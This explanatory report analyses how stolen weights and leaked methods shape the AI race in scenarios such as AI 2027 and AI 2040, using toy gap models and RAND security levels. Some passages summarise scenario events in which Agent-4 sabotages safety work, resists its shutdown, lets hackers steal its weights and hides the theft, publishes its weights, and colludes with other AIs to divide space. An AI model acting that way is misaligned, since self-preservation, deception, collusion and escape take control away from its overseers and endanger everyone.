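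| December 2027, slowdown ending | Neither | Neither | Similar capability | OpenBrain switches to a safer, weaker model |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | OpenBrain (multiplier 200) | DeepCent (multiplier 150) | No figure in months | OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' chips |

After the theft, OpenBrain protects its weights by closing most of its data centres' high-bandwidth connections. Methods are harder to protect, because people can pass them on in conversation, and some OpenBrain employees live with people from other AI companies. New security clearances remove all but one of the Chinese spies. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last one, who has already told China about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. From then on, DeepCent has to work without further thefts or reports from spies.

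*Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's blog post announcing the scenario, describes China as maintaining "near-parity" after the theft. This fairly describes the calendar lag. DeepCent's multiplier in August was 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, which matches a lag of two months.

DeepCent's lag in months is a less accurate measure of the gap in research. OpenBrain did about nine months' worth of human-only research in the six months before mid-2026, and nearly three years' worth in the two months before August 2027. So while DeepCent's lag shrank from six months to two, the amount of research separating the companies almost quadrupled. The gap in capability may have grown less than the gap in research, because discoveries get harder to make.

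### What the theft is worth

A rough comparison with OpenBrain's American rivals, which never steal its weights, suggests that theft and spying cut DeepCent's lag by up to four months. In July 2027 the American rivals release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind, even though together they have about half of the world's compute. DeepCent has at most a tenth of the world's compute and is only two months behind. The American companies may have better models that they haven't released, so their actual lag may be shorter.

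If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, it would not have reached Agent-2's level until August 2027. Its multiplier would then have been 3 instead of 10.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the theft itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their normal speed. By the same rule, researchers with half the compute would work at about 76%. If DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in February, loses a month getting Agent-2 to run well on its mixture of chips, and then repeats OpenBrain's progress at 76% of the speed, it would be 2.2 months behind in August and 2.9 months behind in November, close to the two and three months in the story.

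The gaps after February are therefore about as large as a chip shortage would produce if nothing else leaked. The capture of the last spy also has no visible effect, since the lag grows by about a month every three months both before and after it. Perhaps the secrets were worth little by then, or perhaps the chip shortage hurt DeepCent more than this estimate implies and the secrets made up the difference. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

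In AI 2027, Russia's spies routinely steal methods from American companies, but Russia gains little from the thefts because it has no notable AI project that could apply the methods.

### How the lead shapes both endings

In October 2027, a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned (it has goals its developers didn't intend) and is sabotaging their safety work. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is just two months behind. The committee votes 6–4, in favor of stopping in one ending and against it in the other.

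In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. By November its lead is three months, and China offers major concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop when they are winning, and the President agrees. A lead of two or three months thus seems too short for OpenBrain to slow down without risking it, but long enough that its leaders won't trade it for concessions.

The lead also does the United States no lasting good. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of people. DeepCent's AI is weaker than OpenBrain's but still strong enough to be worth bargaining with. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, later reach a deal, and in 2030 the AI they jointly design kills almost everyone.

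In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1's multiplier is only 20, down from Agent-4's 70 and lower than OpenBrain's multiplier in August. OpenBrain therefore loses at least two months of progress and its whole lead by switching.

The US government shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times China's share, and the extra compute puts OpenBrain back in the lead by February 2028. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%. When the two countries' AIs divide up the resources of space in July, the American AI gets most of them because its side is stronger.

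In *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained why even this ending is so precarious. The team tried for some time to write a version in which developers had more than two or three months to make their AI safe, but they couldn't find a way for world politics to allow it that still seemed realistic.

With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have given up two months of progress and still been four months ahead. In October 2027, DeepCent would have been where OpenBrain was in April, with an AI that had only recently become able to do all of the coding. American officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare. If so, the theft may have prevented a decisive strategic advantage.

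### If the lag were near zero, or the leak stayed open

If DeepCent were level with OpenBrain in October, OpenBrain couldn't slow down at all without falling behind, so the case for racing would be stronger. A level race might also make both sides more willing to agree on a pause, though in the slowdown ending the companies are level in December 2027 and diplomats discuss several agreements, but the two countries sign none. Neither country wants to seem to give in, neither trusts the other to comply, and the American advantage in chips gives the United States less reason to compromise. A story with almost no lag in ideas would therefore still need an account of what the countries do about chips.

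Lifland told Filan that if the lag between American companies were near zero, they would probably release their models sooner, so the public would know more about what AI could do. The companies would be racing one another as well as China, which could make them less careful. But no single company would control the best AI, and some companies' AIs might be aligned while others weren't.

Lifland also thought that one company might pull ahead in a close race. A two-month lead during a fast takeoff could mean having far better AI, and the leader might be able to buy chips from rivals that could do less with them. The government might also favour one company so strongly that the others couldn't compete.

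If the leak had continued, China would also have obtained Agent-3 and Agent-4. An American slowdown would then have slowed China somewhat, because there would have been nothing better to steal. But DeepCent might have kept using Agent-4 after OpenBrain shut it down, leaving China with the misaligned AI that the slowdown was meant to remove.

Safety methods could have leaked too. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows that OpenBrain had trouble with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault. DeepCent picks a remedy largely out of wishful thinking, and its AI stays misaligned. A spy at OpenBrain in January 2028 could have told DeepCent about the training method that worked. More leakage would have reduced the American lead, but it might also have given both countries an AI they could trust.

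### What came from forecasts and what from the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues published several forecasts with the scenario, and these support some of its assumptions better than others. According to Lifland, the team did much of the work on compute early and used the results directly in the story. The compute figures were also fairly easy to adjust later.

The Chinese share of compute is one of the better-supported assumptions in AI 2027. In the scenario, China has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it added, about 800,000 are Chinese-made, 450,000 smuggled and 250,000 legally imported.

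The team finished the takeoff forecast later. It influenced the time between milestones such as full coding automation and superintelligence, but Lifland said it mainly explained the team's reasoning. Making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting much of the story, so they made few changes.

The lags have less support. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they "imagine" a lag of 3 to 9 months for other companies. To support DeepCent's six-month lag, they compare two real models in a footnote. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the competing model o1. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something comparable to R1 before o1's release. This is a good reason not to measure lags by release dates alone, but it doesn't show that the gap was six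 months, or that it would still be six months a year and a half later.

AI 2027 has a single leader partly because the team started writing in early 2024, when, as Lifland remembered it, OpenAI was probably ahead. The team assumed that the future would look similar. The race seemed closer by the time they published, but narrowing OpenBrain's lead would have affected the whole scenario, so they kept it far ahead. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely and that the team could probably have foreseen it. He attributes OpenAI's early lead mostly to its head start in using much more compute than its competitors. He said that if the team could have guessed that compute wouldn't be very concentrated, they should also have been able to guess that the race would be close.

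If Lifland is right about OpenAI, secrecy was not the main reason for the fixed lag between American companies, and a company could lose its lead because its rivals bought more chips, even if it leaked nothing.

### Would China steal only once?

One reader objected online that the story underestimates China's ability to steal from OpenBrain. In the story, China already has insiders at the company, understands how it builds its models and has stolen its secrets for years. The reader said it seemed naive to assume that China could take the weights only once or twice, especially when it could also distil the models from their outputs.

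One of the scenario's authors largely agreed. He thought it very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and said the choice to include only one theft had been a toss-up. The team had two main reasons for it. OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so it would gain too little from a second theft to justify the extra effort.

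The second reason is weaker than it looks, because it measures the gain in calendar months rather than in research progress. In February 2027, closing a six-month lag gave China about a year's worth of human-only research. In October, closing a two-month lag would have given it about six years' worth. Measured in research progress, a second theft would have been worth much more than the first.

The first reason is stronger. Agent-2's weights are about 3 terabytes, and in the story the thieves copy them from about 25 servers in under two hours. Agent-3's are about 10 terabytes, and after OpenBrain restricts its connections, a similar theft would take more than three months. A rival two months behind would probably match the stolen model through its own research before the copying finished. China could try a more invasive operation, but American intelligence expects to notice the preparations.

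The restriction works only if the file stays large. If thieves could compress it to a tenth of its size, copying it would take less than two weeks, and China would again make up most of its two-month lag. A reviewer who had commented on the scenario before publication doubted the restriction partly for this reason. He had come to expect smaller models and better compression, and guessed that China would steal at least the results of the later stages of training from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. He also noted that the security forecast left out distillation of the skills a model learned in those later stages.

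Even so, the same reviewer defended the claim that thefts would be few. OpenBrain builds only three main models in 2027 before December, when its security is forecast to reach the highest level, so two thefts would take two of the three. An operation that takes months can happen only a few times before AI becomes extremely powerful. This defence depends on a fast takeoff and on security improving quickly. If either took longer, a capable thief would have more opportunities.

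### What the authors have changed since

In November 2025, the team added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, not their median. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and about 2030 by the time of Lifland's interview, which was recorded earlier in 2026 and released in August. Lifland had moved his own median for the automation of coding from 2030 to 2032, though he expected to bring it forward again.

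The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, and by November 2026 it again expected AI research to be automated in 2027. It had predicted a race with one clear leader, but it now recommends the slower path of *AI 2040*, which according to Axios would spread power across more companies and countries.

Lifland's view of takeoff speed could matter more for leakage than the change in dates. In the interview, he gave a median of about two years from the automation of coding to superintelligence, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten years. Takeoff in the story lasts nine months, so a two-month lag is more than a fifth of it, but it would be only a twelfth of a two-year takeoff. A thief who needed three months for each operation could complete eight in two years, compared with three in nine months.

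## Later scenarios with smaller gaps, shared research or blocked copying

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes a lag of a few months and a single theft. Other scenarios assume that companies can keep their secrets, that the leading American developer starts 2027 only a month ahead of two others, that the government stops rivals from copying, or that everyone publishes. These scenarios usually also differ in other ways, such as chip supply or government competence, so leakage assumptions alone rarely explain their different endings.

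### A lead that depends on secrecy

In June 2024, the year before AI 2027 appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he expected American developers to be years ahead of Chinese ones, but only if they protected their algorithmic secrets. Otherwise, he warned, the American developers would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

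Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a developer with two years of secret progress can match a rival with ten times as many chips, and a developer with four years can match one with 100 times as many. He thought a developer could accumulate secrets equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute before AGI. He guessed that American export controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers. A year of algorithmic progress offsets about that much, so leaking a year's worth of ideas would cancel the effect of the controls.

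He also expected secrets to matter more than they had in the past. When developers published most of their methods, companies differed mainly in money and chips, but the leading ones had since stopped publishing. They were also running out of training text and would need a new method to keep improving. A rival without that method would be stuck however many chips it bought. If he was right, one leaked idea could help a rival more than years of steady copying.

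Aschenbrenner most feared a theft of model weights just before takeoff. Whoever stole a model that could do AI research could start their own takeoff, and the American lead would vanish. In AI 2027, a similar theft helps China less because China is short of chips. Aschenbrenner didn't count on a chip shortage to limit the damage, since he thought China might eventually build larger data centres than the United States.

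He thought a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time to make AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He also thought companies could keep their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a breakthrough. Some trading firms already protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He argued that even if security slowed American research by 10%, keeping the other 90% of the progress as a national advantage would be better than having no advantage.

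His deadline passed in June 2026. Two months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated the American lead at four to eight months, far less than the years he thought secrecy could secure. This fits his warning but doesn't confirm it, because Chinese developers could also have stayed close through distillation, smuggled chips or their own discoveries. The more optimistic part of his forecast remains untested because American companies haven't adopted security as strict as he wanted.

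### Three American companies that start a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by a researcher working with the team, rewrites AI 2027 with a closer race. OpenBrain enters 2027 only a month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and the writer expected this to continue. China is still more than six months behind and still steals Agent-2.

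The one-month gap between the American companies doesn't last. OpenBrain starts letting its models reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read, and NeuroMorph quickly does the same. Elaris experiments with it but holds back, because it makes bad behaviour harder to catch. By August, Elaris is falling further behind even though it has more compute. It adopts neuralese only after learning from NeuroMorph's research on interpreting what happens inside models. A single diffusion rate for all ideas wouldn't capture this delay, because Elaris knows about the faster method and chooses not to use it.

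The biggest leak comes from Agent-4, an AI that expects OpenBrain to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the theft. After the US government does order the shutdown, China takes the lead for the first time. Bostrom expected fewer leaks from a project run by an AI whose parts shared the same goals. The copies of Agent-4 do share their goals, but those goals include escaping from the company.

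Agent-4 later posts its own weights online, and more than a dozen countries begin using it. This doesn't make them equal to the United States, which has far more chips. The President arranges the sale of most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph, and by December the United States has narrowly regained the lead. The American, Chinese and escaped AIs then negotiate a treaty that stops the race. They also secretly agree to divide up space, with only a quarter going to the American AI and the people it serves.

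It's hard to say how much of this ending follows from the one-month gap, because the writer also had Agent-4 resist its shutdown and made alignment slightly easier and the government more competent. More companies make it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, and competition for customers lets the public see powerful models sooner. But the writer gave little weight to the danger that a close race makes companies careless, because OpenBrain already spent only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027. The story is therefore weak evidence that a closer race is safer.

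### Stopping the copying

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) contains two scenarios that differ mainly in what the US government does about Chinese copying and access to chips. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It credited Chinese developers with world-class talent but thought they stayed close through two workarounds. They smuggled restricted American chips or used them by renting computers abroad. They also distilled American models on a large scale and used those models to speed up their own research.

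If the government stops both, Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months. China would not match the models American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would set the rules for AI, and China would have more reason to cooperate on safety. If the government does nothing, Chinese models would be a few months behind in 2028 and approaching parity. Companies on both sides would then feel pressure to release models quickly.

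Anthropic supports the range of 12 to 24 months with evidence about chips and copying rather than a model, but the pace it implies can be roughly calculated. Suppose Chinese developers were six months behind in May 2026. To be 12 months behind at the end of 2028, they would have to cover 25 months of American progress in 31 months, or about 80% of the American pace. To be 24 months behind, they would have to slow to about 42%. Parrack estimates that a leading American company's extra compute might make its research 1.9 times as fast, which implies a Chinese pace of about 53%, between those two figures.

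Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if copying stops almost completely, but the policies Anthropic proposes wouldn't stop researchers from changing jobs or spies from stealing methods. The scenarios also restrict chips and copying together, so they can't show how much each contributes. The two are hard to separate in practice because distilling a model effectively takes a certain amount of compute.

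Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells access to models that Chinese developers distil and then compete with at lower prices. It wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and the government to tighten chip controls and promote American AI abroad. This interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for estimates from people who don't gain from a large lead.

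### Publishing research by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, recommends publishing nearly all frontier research so that rivals can catch up. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that slower progress and open research would naturally let other companies and countries reach the frontier. He considers it dangerous for a few companies or one government to control the best AI.

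Under the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies do their research in special data centres, where anyone can buy compute and run experiments with the same access as the companies' own researchers. Nobody can look directly at the model weights or certain training data. Other information can leave the data centres, but only at about one megabyte per second, and a copy of everything that leaves goes into a public database. A 10-terabyte model, the size of Agent-3 in AI 2027, would take almost four months to leave even using the whole connection.

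The project also considered more secretive arrangements and estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each one.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research sites | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and partly censored reports | About 47% |
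| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, and researchers must stay on site | About 14% |

In all three arrangements, guarded data centres that serve customers also receive the weights.

By these estimates, publishing adds only 20 percentage points to what leaks when researchers can go home, because researchers remember most methods. The project acknowledges that the estimates are very rough, and its members aren't security experts. The estimates also don't cover how quickly methods leak. A method counts as leaked whether it reaches a rival the next day or three years later, though the delay makes a large difference to the rival's lag.

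### Ideas that travel and ideas that don't

Under total transparency, only about two-thirds of algorithmic progress leaks, because some kinds are hard to pass on. *AI 2040* gives new model architectures and better optimisation algorithms as examples of progress that spreads easily. A researcher can describe them in a paper, and a rival can then implement them.

Other progress takes more than knowing an idea. Developers train models in huge libraries of simulated tasks, and a rival that knows how the libraries work still has to build or steal them. Some software runs well only on chips designed for it. Other methods help only at a scale that small projects can't reach. *AI 2040* therefore proposes rules that steer companies toward these kinds of progress and away from new architectures.

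Above all, the plan aims to get most improvement from larger training runs. Suppose AI in the inspected data centres gains a factor of 100 in effective compute. If a factor of 10 comes from new chips and a factor of 10 from published ideas, a secret project could gain up to a factor of 10 from the ideas without adding chips. If a factor of 50 comes from chips and a factor of 2 from ideas, the companies make the same progress, but the secret project gains at most a factor of 2.

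Relying on chips also makes the plan easier to reverse. If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the chips the other has added since the agreement began, either with built-in kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries under the agreement. Nobody can take back published ideas, so a race that restarted in 2038 with the old number of chips would still begin with eight years of new methods.

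Governments may find it difficult to control the balance. They can count chips and issue tradable permits for them, but in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. Publication should help by reducing the reward for new ideas, as in Gan's model of labs that share every finding. For example, a company has little reason to develop neuralese if its rivals can copy the method at once. One reader replied that being first might still bring some benefit.

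### What a hidden project could do

Critics object that published ideas would also reach a government that was secretly breaking the agreement. *AI 2040* accepts this but relies on a shortage of chips to limit the secret project. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander reports that inspectors should be able to find at least 98.5% of China's existing chips. He says a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

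One version of the scenario follows a secret project of this kind in China. It has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. A reader was baffled that it would take more than ten years when companies that kept racing from 2030 would take about one. The reply was that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project has very little.

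The reply is reasonable, but the result depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The companies have about 200 times as many research chips as the secret project. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, which would make the project about 14 times slower than the companies, so work that takes them one year would take it from 2030 to 2044. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute work at 40% of their normal speed, which would make the project only about eight times slower. It would then finish in 2038, two years before the plan allows superintelligence. Neither calculation includes what the project learns from published research, which would speed it up.

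Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a project this large. The AI Futures Project also expects better verification technology and lie detectors to make everyone confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. This reduces the danger, but it means the plan relies on detection as well as a shortage of chips.

A more serious danger is that someone publishes a method so efficient that it needs few chips. One critic wanted to prevent this by making it a crime to share advanced AI research with people who lack a security clearance, much as the United States restricts information about nuclear weapons. The critic quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a future type of AI to make training superintelligence cheap enough for tens of thousands of groups.

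Defenders of the plan gave several replies. One estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of compute, so a small group is unlikely to make or use such a discovery. Another pointed out that sharing the method only between the American and Chinese governments might not save the agreement, because either could secretly run the method. Kokotajlo worried that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments could limit the harm.

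The 90% figure doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, because he expects a type of AI unlike today's. If he is right, publishing research could undo the protection provided by counting chips. The AI Futures Project accepts some risk of this kind because it considers badly designed regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Regulators today depend heavily on experts employed by the companies they regulate, whereas under Plan A anyone could check the evidence.

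### Why the leader would agree

The plan would also require the United States to give up part of its lead. In the Planned Obsolescence post, a METR employee writes that she likes total transparency but that the country would lose "a huge chunk" of its lead over China. It would also wipe out much of the value of American companies' secrets. She expects governments to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also predicts opposition from leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch.

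Kokotajlo answers that the leader has its own reasons to stop racing. He thinks that under current conditions, its AI is more likely than not to turn on it, and that whoever controls superintelligence could end American democracy. A lead is worth much less to a country that expects to lose control of its own AI. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy has less reason to give up a lead.

The size of the lead also affects which side wants an agreement. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic put the American lead at about eight months and doubted that China would accept intrusive inspections to escape a threat it might not notice. A member of the AI Futures Project conceded that the case that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one.

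Fast leakage could therefore make America more willing to sign and China less willing, while slow leakage could do the reverse. In *AI 2040*, America signs despite a clear lead because its leaders are unusually wise. The AI Futures Project gives anything like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Exercises that begin after a theft

In tabletop exercises, players act as governments, companies or AIs and make the decisions that a scenario writer would otherwise make as events unfold. Kokotajlo found the treaty at the end of the three-company story a little too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar crises and agreements happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's exercises.

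The project's exercise begins after China has stolen the leading model's weights. Its outcomes can suggest how people might respond when a rival suddenly catches up, for example by tightening security or offering a deal. They can't show how likely such a theft is. Even if players often sign treaties, that doesn't show that the theft made a treaty more likely, because they might have signed one without it. To test that, the organisers could start some groups with the weights secure and China six months behind, keeping everything else the same.

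## What a rival gains from stolen weights and from leaked methods

Whether China stays level with the United States after stealing model weights depends on what else it learns. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that stolen methods give a rival a "generative advantage" that stolen weights do not, because the rival can apply the methods to one model after another. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. A rival that had learned this technique before it was public would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

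A forecaster has to model stolen weights and leaked methods differently. A theft of weights raises the rival's capability once, to the level of the stolen model, on a date the forecaster has to choose. Leaked methods keep arriving and speed up the rival's progress, so the forecaster has to choose a rate for them. The two overlap a little in practice, since a rival can learn some of the methods from the weights.

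### Early theft, late theft and a steady leak

The following example is the author's own. One unit of capability is the progress made in a month before AI began to speed up research. The leader advances 10 units a month for six months. The follower starts 6 units behind and advances 3 units a month through its own research. G is the gap after t months.

- **No leak:** the gap grows by 7 units a month, so G = 6 + 7t.
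- **One theft in month s:** the gap falls to zero on the day of the theft and then grows by 7 units a month, so G = 7(t − s).
- **Steady leak:** the follower continuously copies a share q of the gap per month, so dG/dt = 7 − qG. The solution is G = 7/q − (7/q − 6)e^(−qt).

| Case | Gap after six months | Calendar lag at that point | Average gap over the six months | Growth of the gap at the end |
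|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 48 units | 4.8 months | 27 units | 7 units a month |
| Theft at month 1 | 35 units | 3.5 months | 16 units | 7 units a month |
| Theft at month 5 | 7 units | 0.7 months | 20 units | 7 units a month |
| Leak of 10% a month | 34.9 units | 3.5 months | 22 units | 3.5 units a month |

The early theft and the 10% leak end with almost the same gap only because the example stops at six months. If both developers continued for another six months, the gap would be 77 units after the theft and 51 with the leak. The gap could grow without limit after the theft, but with the leak it could never exceed 70 units, because at 70 copying would add the full 7 units a month by which the follower's own progress trails the leader's.

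A stolen model soon falls behind the leader's newest one. After the theft at month 1, the leader rebuilds its original lead of 6 units in 26 days. A thief who waits gets a better model, which is why China's leaders in AI 2027 wait until they can take Agent-2. In the example, the theft lifts the follower by 13 units at month 1 and by 41 at month 5. But a follower that waits until month 5 is 41 units behind just before the theft, when the leader might already be able to attack it. A follower that wanted the smallest average gap would steal the model about two and a half months in.

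The next table varies the theft date and gives the leak rate that would produce the same final gap.

| Month of theft | Gap after six months | Leak rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 units | 4% a month |
| 1 | 35 units | 10% a month |
| 2 | 28 units | 18% a month |
| 3 | 21 units | 29% a month |
| 4 | 14 units | 48% a month |
| 5 | 7 units | 100% a month |

These are continuous rates, so even 100% a month doesn't close the gap completely. Each month of waiting takes 7 units off the final gap, but raising the leak rate helps less and less. Doubling it from 5% to 10% cuts the final gap from 41 units to 35, and halving that 35-unit gap would require a rate of about 37%. Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6% would leave a gap of 34 units here, about the same as one theft at month 1, although Gan measures capability on a different scale.

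### If the thief can run what it stole

The example assumes that the follower still advances only 3 units a month after a theft. If the follower has enough chips to use the stolen model for its own research, and this raises its speed to v units a month, the gap after six months is (10 − v)(6 − s).

If Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about compute is right, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would advance 4 units a month, and a theft at month 1 would leave it 30 units behind instead of 35. A thief with half the leader's chips would advance 7.6 units a month and finish 12 units behind.

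A thief with plenty of chips therefore loses more by waiting. The extra speed gains it 23 units after a theft at month 1, but less than 5 after a theft at month 5. The later theft still leaves the smaller final gap, 2.4 units, though the difference is much smaller than before. Assuming a constant v probably overstates how well the thief would do, because the leader's research would keep accelerating as it built better models, and the thief would have to train its own successor to the stolen model.

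Delays reduce the value of both kinds of leakage. If the thief needs a month to get the stolen model running and can't build on it until then, its final gap is 3 units larger. If it needs two months to train a model with leaked methods, its final gap in the 10% leak case is 39 units instead of 35.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a group without the compute, data or engineers to use a stolen method might still sell it to someone who has them. Some methods give an advantage for only weeks before other researchers find them independently or invent something better, while others could stay unique for years. Takeoff would probably shorten these periods. If new methods replaced old ones ten times as fast, a method that would have kept its value for ten months would keep it for one.

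### How well developers protect their weights

A forecaster who includes a theft in a scenario needs some idea of how hard it would be. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) gives AI developers and policymakers a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same attackers to define five levels for methods. The last column of the table gives examples of what they think a developer would have to add at each level to protect its methods.

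| Level | Attackers | Their resources | Added protection for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring of devices and networks |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Staff training, and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, or insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments for information, and a programme to detect disloyal staff |
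| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, and limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated facilities, government-style vetting, perhaps living quarters on site |

The insiders at level 3 have far less money than the criminal groups, but they already have access. Even for level 5, the RAND researchers say only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations.

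Developers don't publish their security levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few starting on level 4. This estimate agrees with the levels Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give. If it is right, the weights are exposed to any state that seriously tries to steal them.

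*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, turns the RAND scale into dated predictions. A developer reaches a given security level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing its best model within two months. This standard is fairly loose over a longer period. A developer that only just met it and faced six independent attempts in a year would have about a 26% chance of at least one theft.

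Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at security level 2 in December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. He expected American developers to reach level 3 in 2026, as their models became useful for AI research and their lead over China mattered more. In his forecast, OpenBrain responds to the theft of Agent-2 by moving to level 4. Getting from level 3 to level 5 takes a top-priority government effort about 12 months. Takeoff in the story lasts nine months, so most of it is over before the weights are safe from the most capable states.

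The levels alone don't give a date for the theft. A developer at level 3 can probably stop a criminal group, but the level's definition doesn't include the probability that a state will try to steal the weights or succeed. Dean relied on his own judgment and on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. The respondents largely agreed about whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and Dean took their answers as a sign that current security falls far short. A forecaster could reasonably date the theft several months earlier or later, and in the example each month changes the final gap by 7 units.

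### Why methods are harder to contain

Dean gave methods a separate scale. He imagined ranking everything a developer learned in the past month by usefulness and writing out the top 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text. A developer reaches a given level on this scale if it has a 95% chance of keeping the corresponding attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of that text.

He compared that kilobyte with the 2 terabytes a month that a thief of weights would have to copy, and called the difference about a millionfold, though his figures give a factor of two billion. Limits on how much data can leave a building therefore do almost nothing to protect methods. Dean also estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to the methods and could probably reproduce them from memory.

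He thought even a fairly amateur attempt might obtain important insights in 2025, and that American developers probably couldn't withstand level 3 attackers through 2026. By then about 2,000 employees would have access. He assumed that about 0.5% of employees with access were passing on secrets at first, roughly the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, and that this would peak at 1%, or about 20 people, in 2026.

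In 2027, automated research lets OpenBrain cut the number of people with access to 200 and then to about 100. If each person had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, going from 200 people to 100 would lower the chance of at least one spy only from 63% to 39%. Dean expected security for American methods to reach level 5 only in 2028, later than security for the weights.

A forecaster can't use Dean's kilobyte directly as a diffusion rate. It is a share of the leader's newest ideas, whereas a diffusion rate is a share of the whole gap. Suppose the follower in the earlier example immediately gets a share p of everything the leader discovers, without duplicating its own research. The gap is then:

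G = 6 + (7 − 10p)t

If p is 10%, the gap after six months is 42 units, compared with 35 when the follower copies 10% of the gap each month. The gap also grows without limit, because the follower never gets the old secrets it missed. To keep the gap at 6 units, 70% of all new progress would have to leak. The AI Futures Project's estimates for AI 2040 are also shares of new progress that leak. Its figure of 67% for total transparency would give a final gap of about 8 units, and its figure of 14% for the most secretive arrangement would give about 40.

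Even this conversion assumes that a tenth of the text is worth a tenth of the progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, for instance, is simple enough to explain in a conversation. A kilobyte could therefore contain most of a month's progress or very little of it.

Their report draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts in AI research and security. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident. Methods are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, so a developer can't lock them in one place as it can a file of weights. The main defence is to divide the research into compartments so that few people know all of it. This can lower productivity, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several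 areas. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones would be worth the lost productivity.

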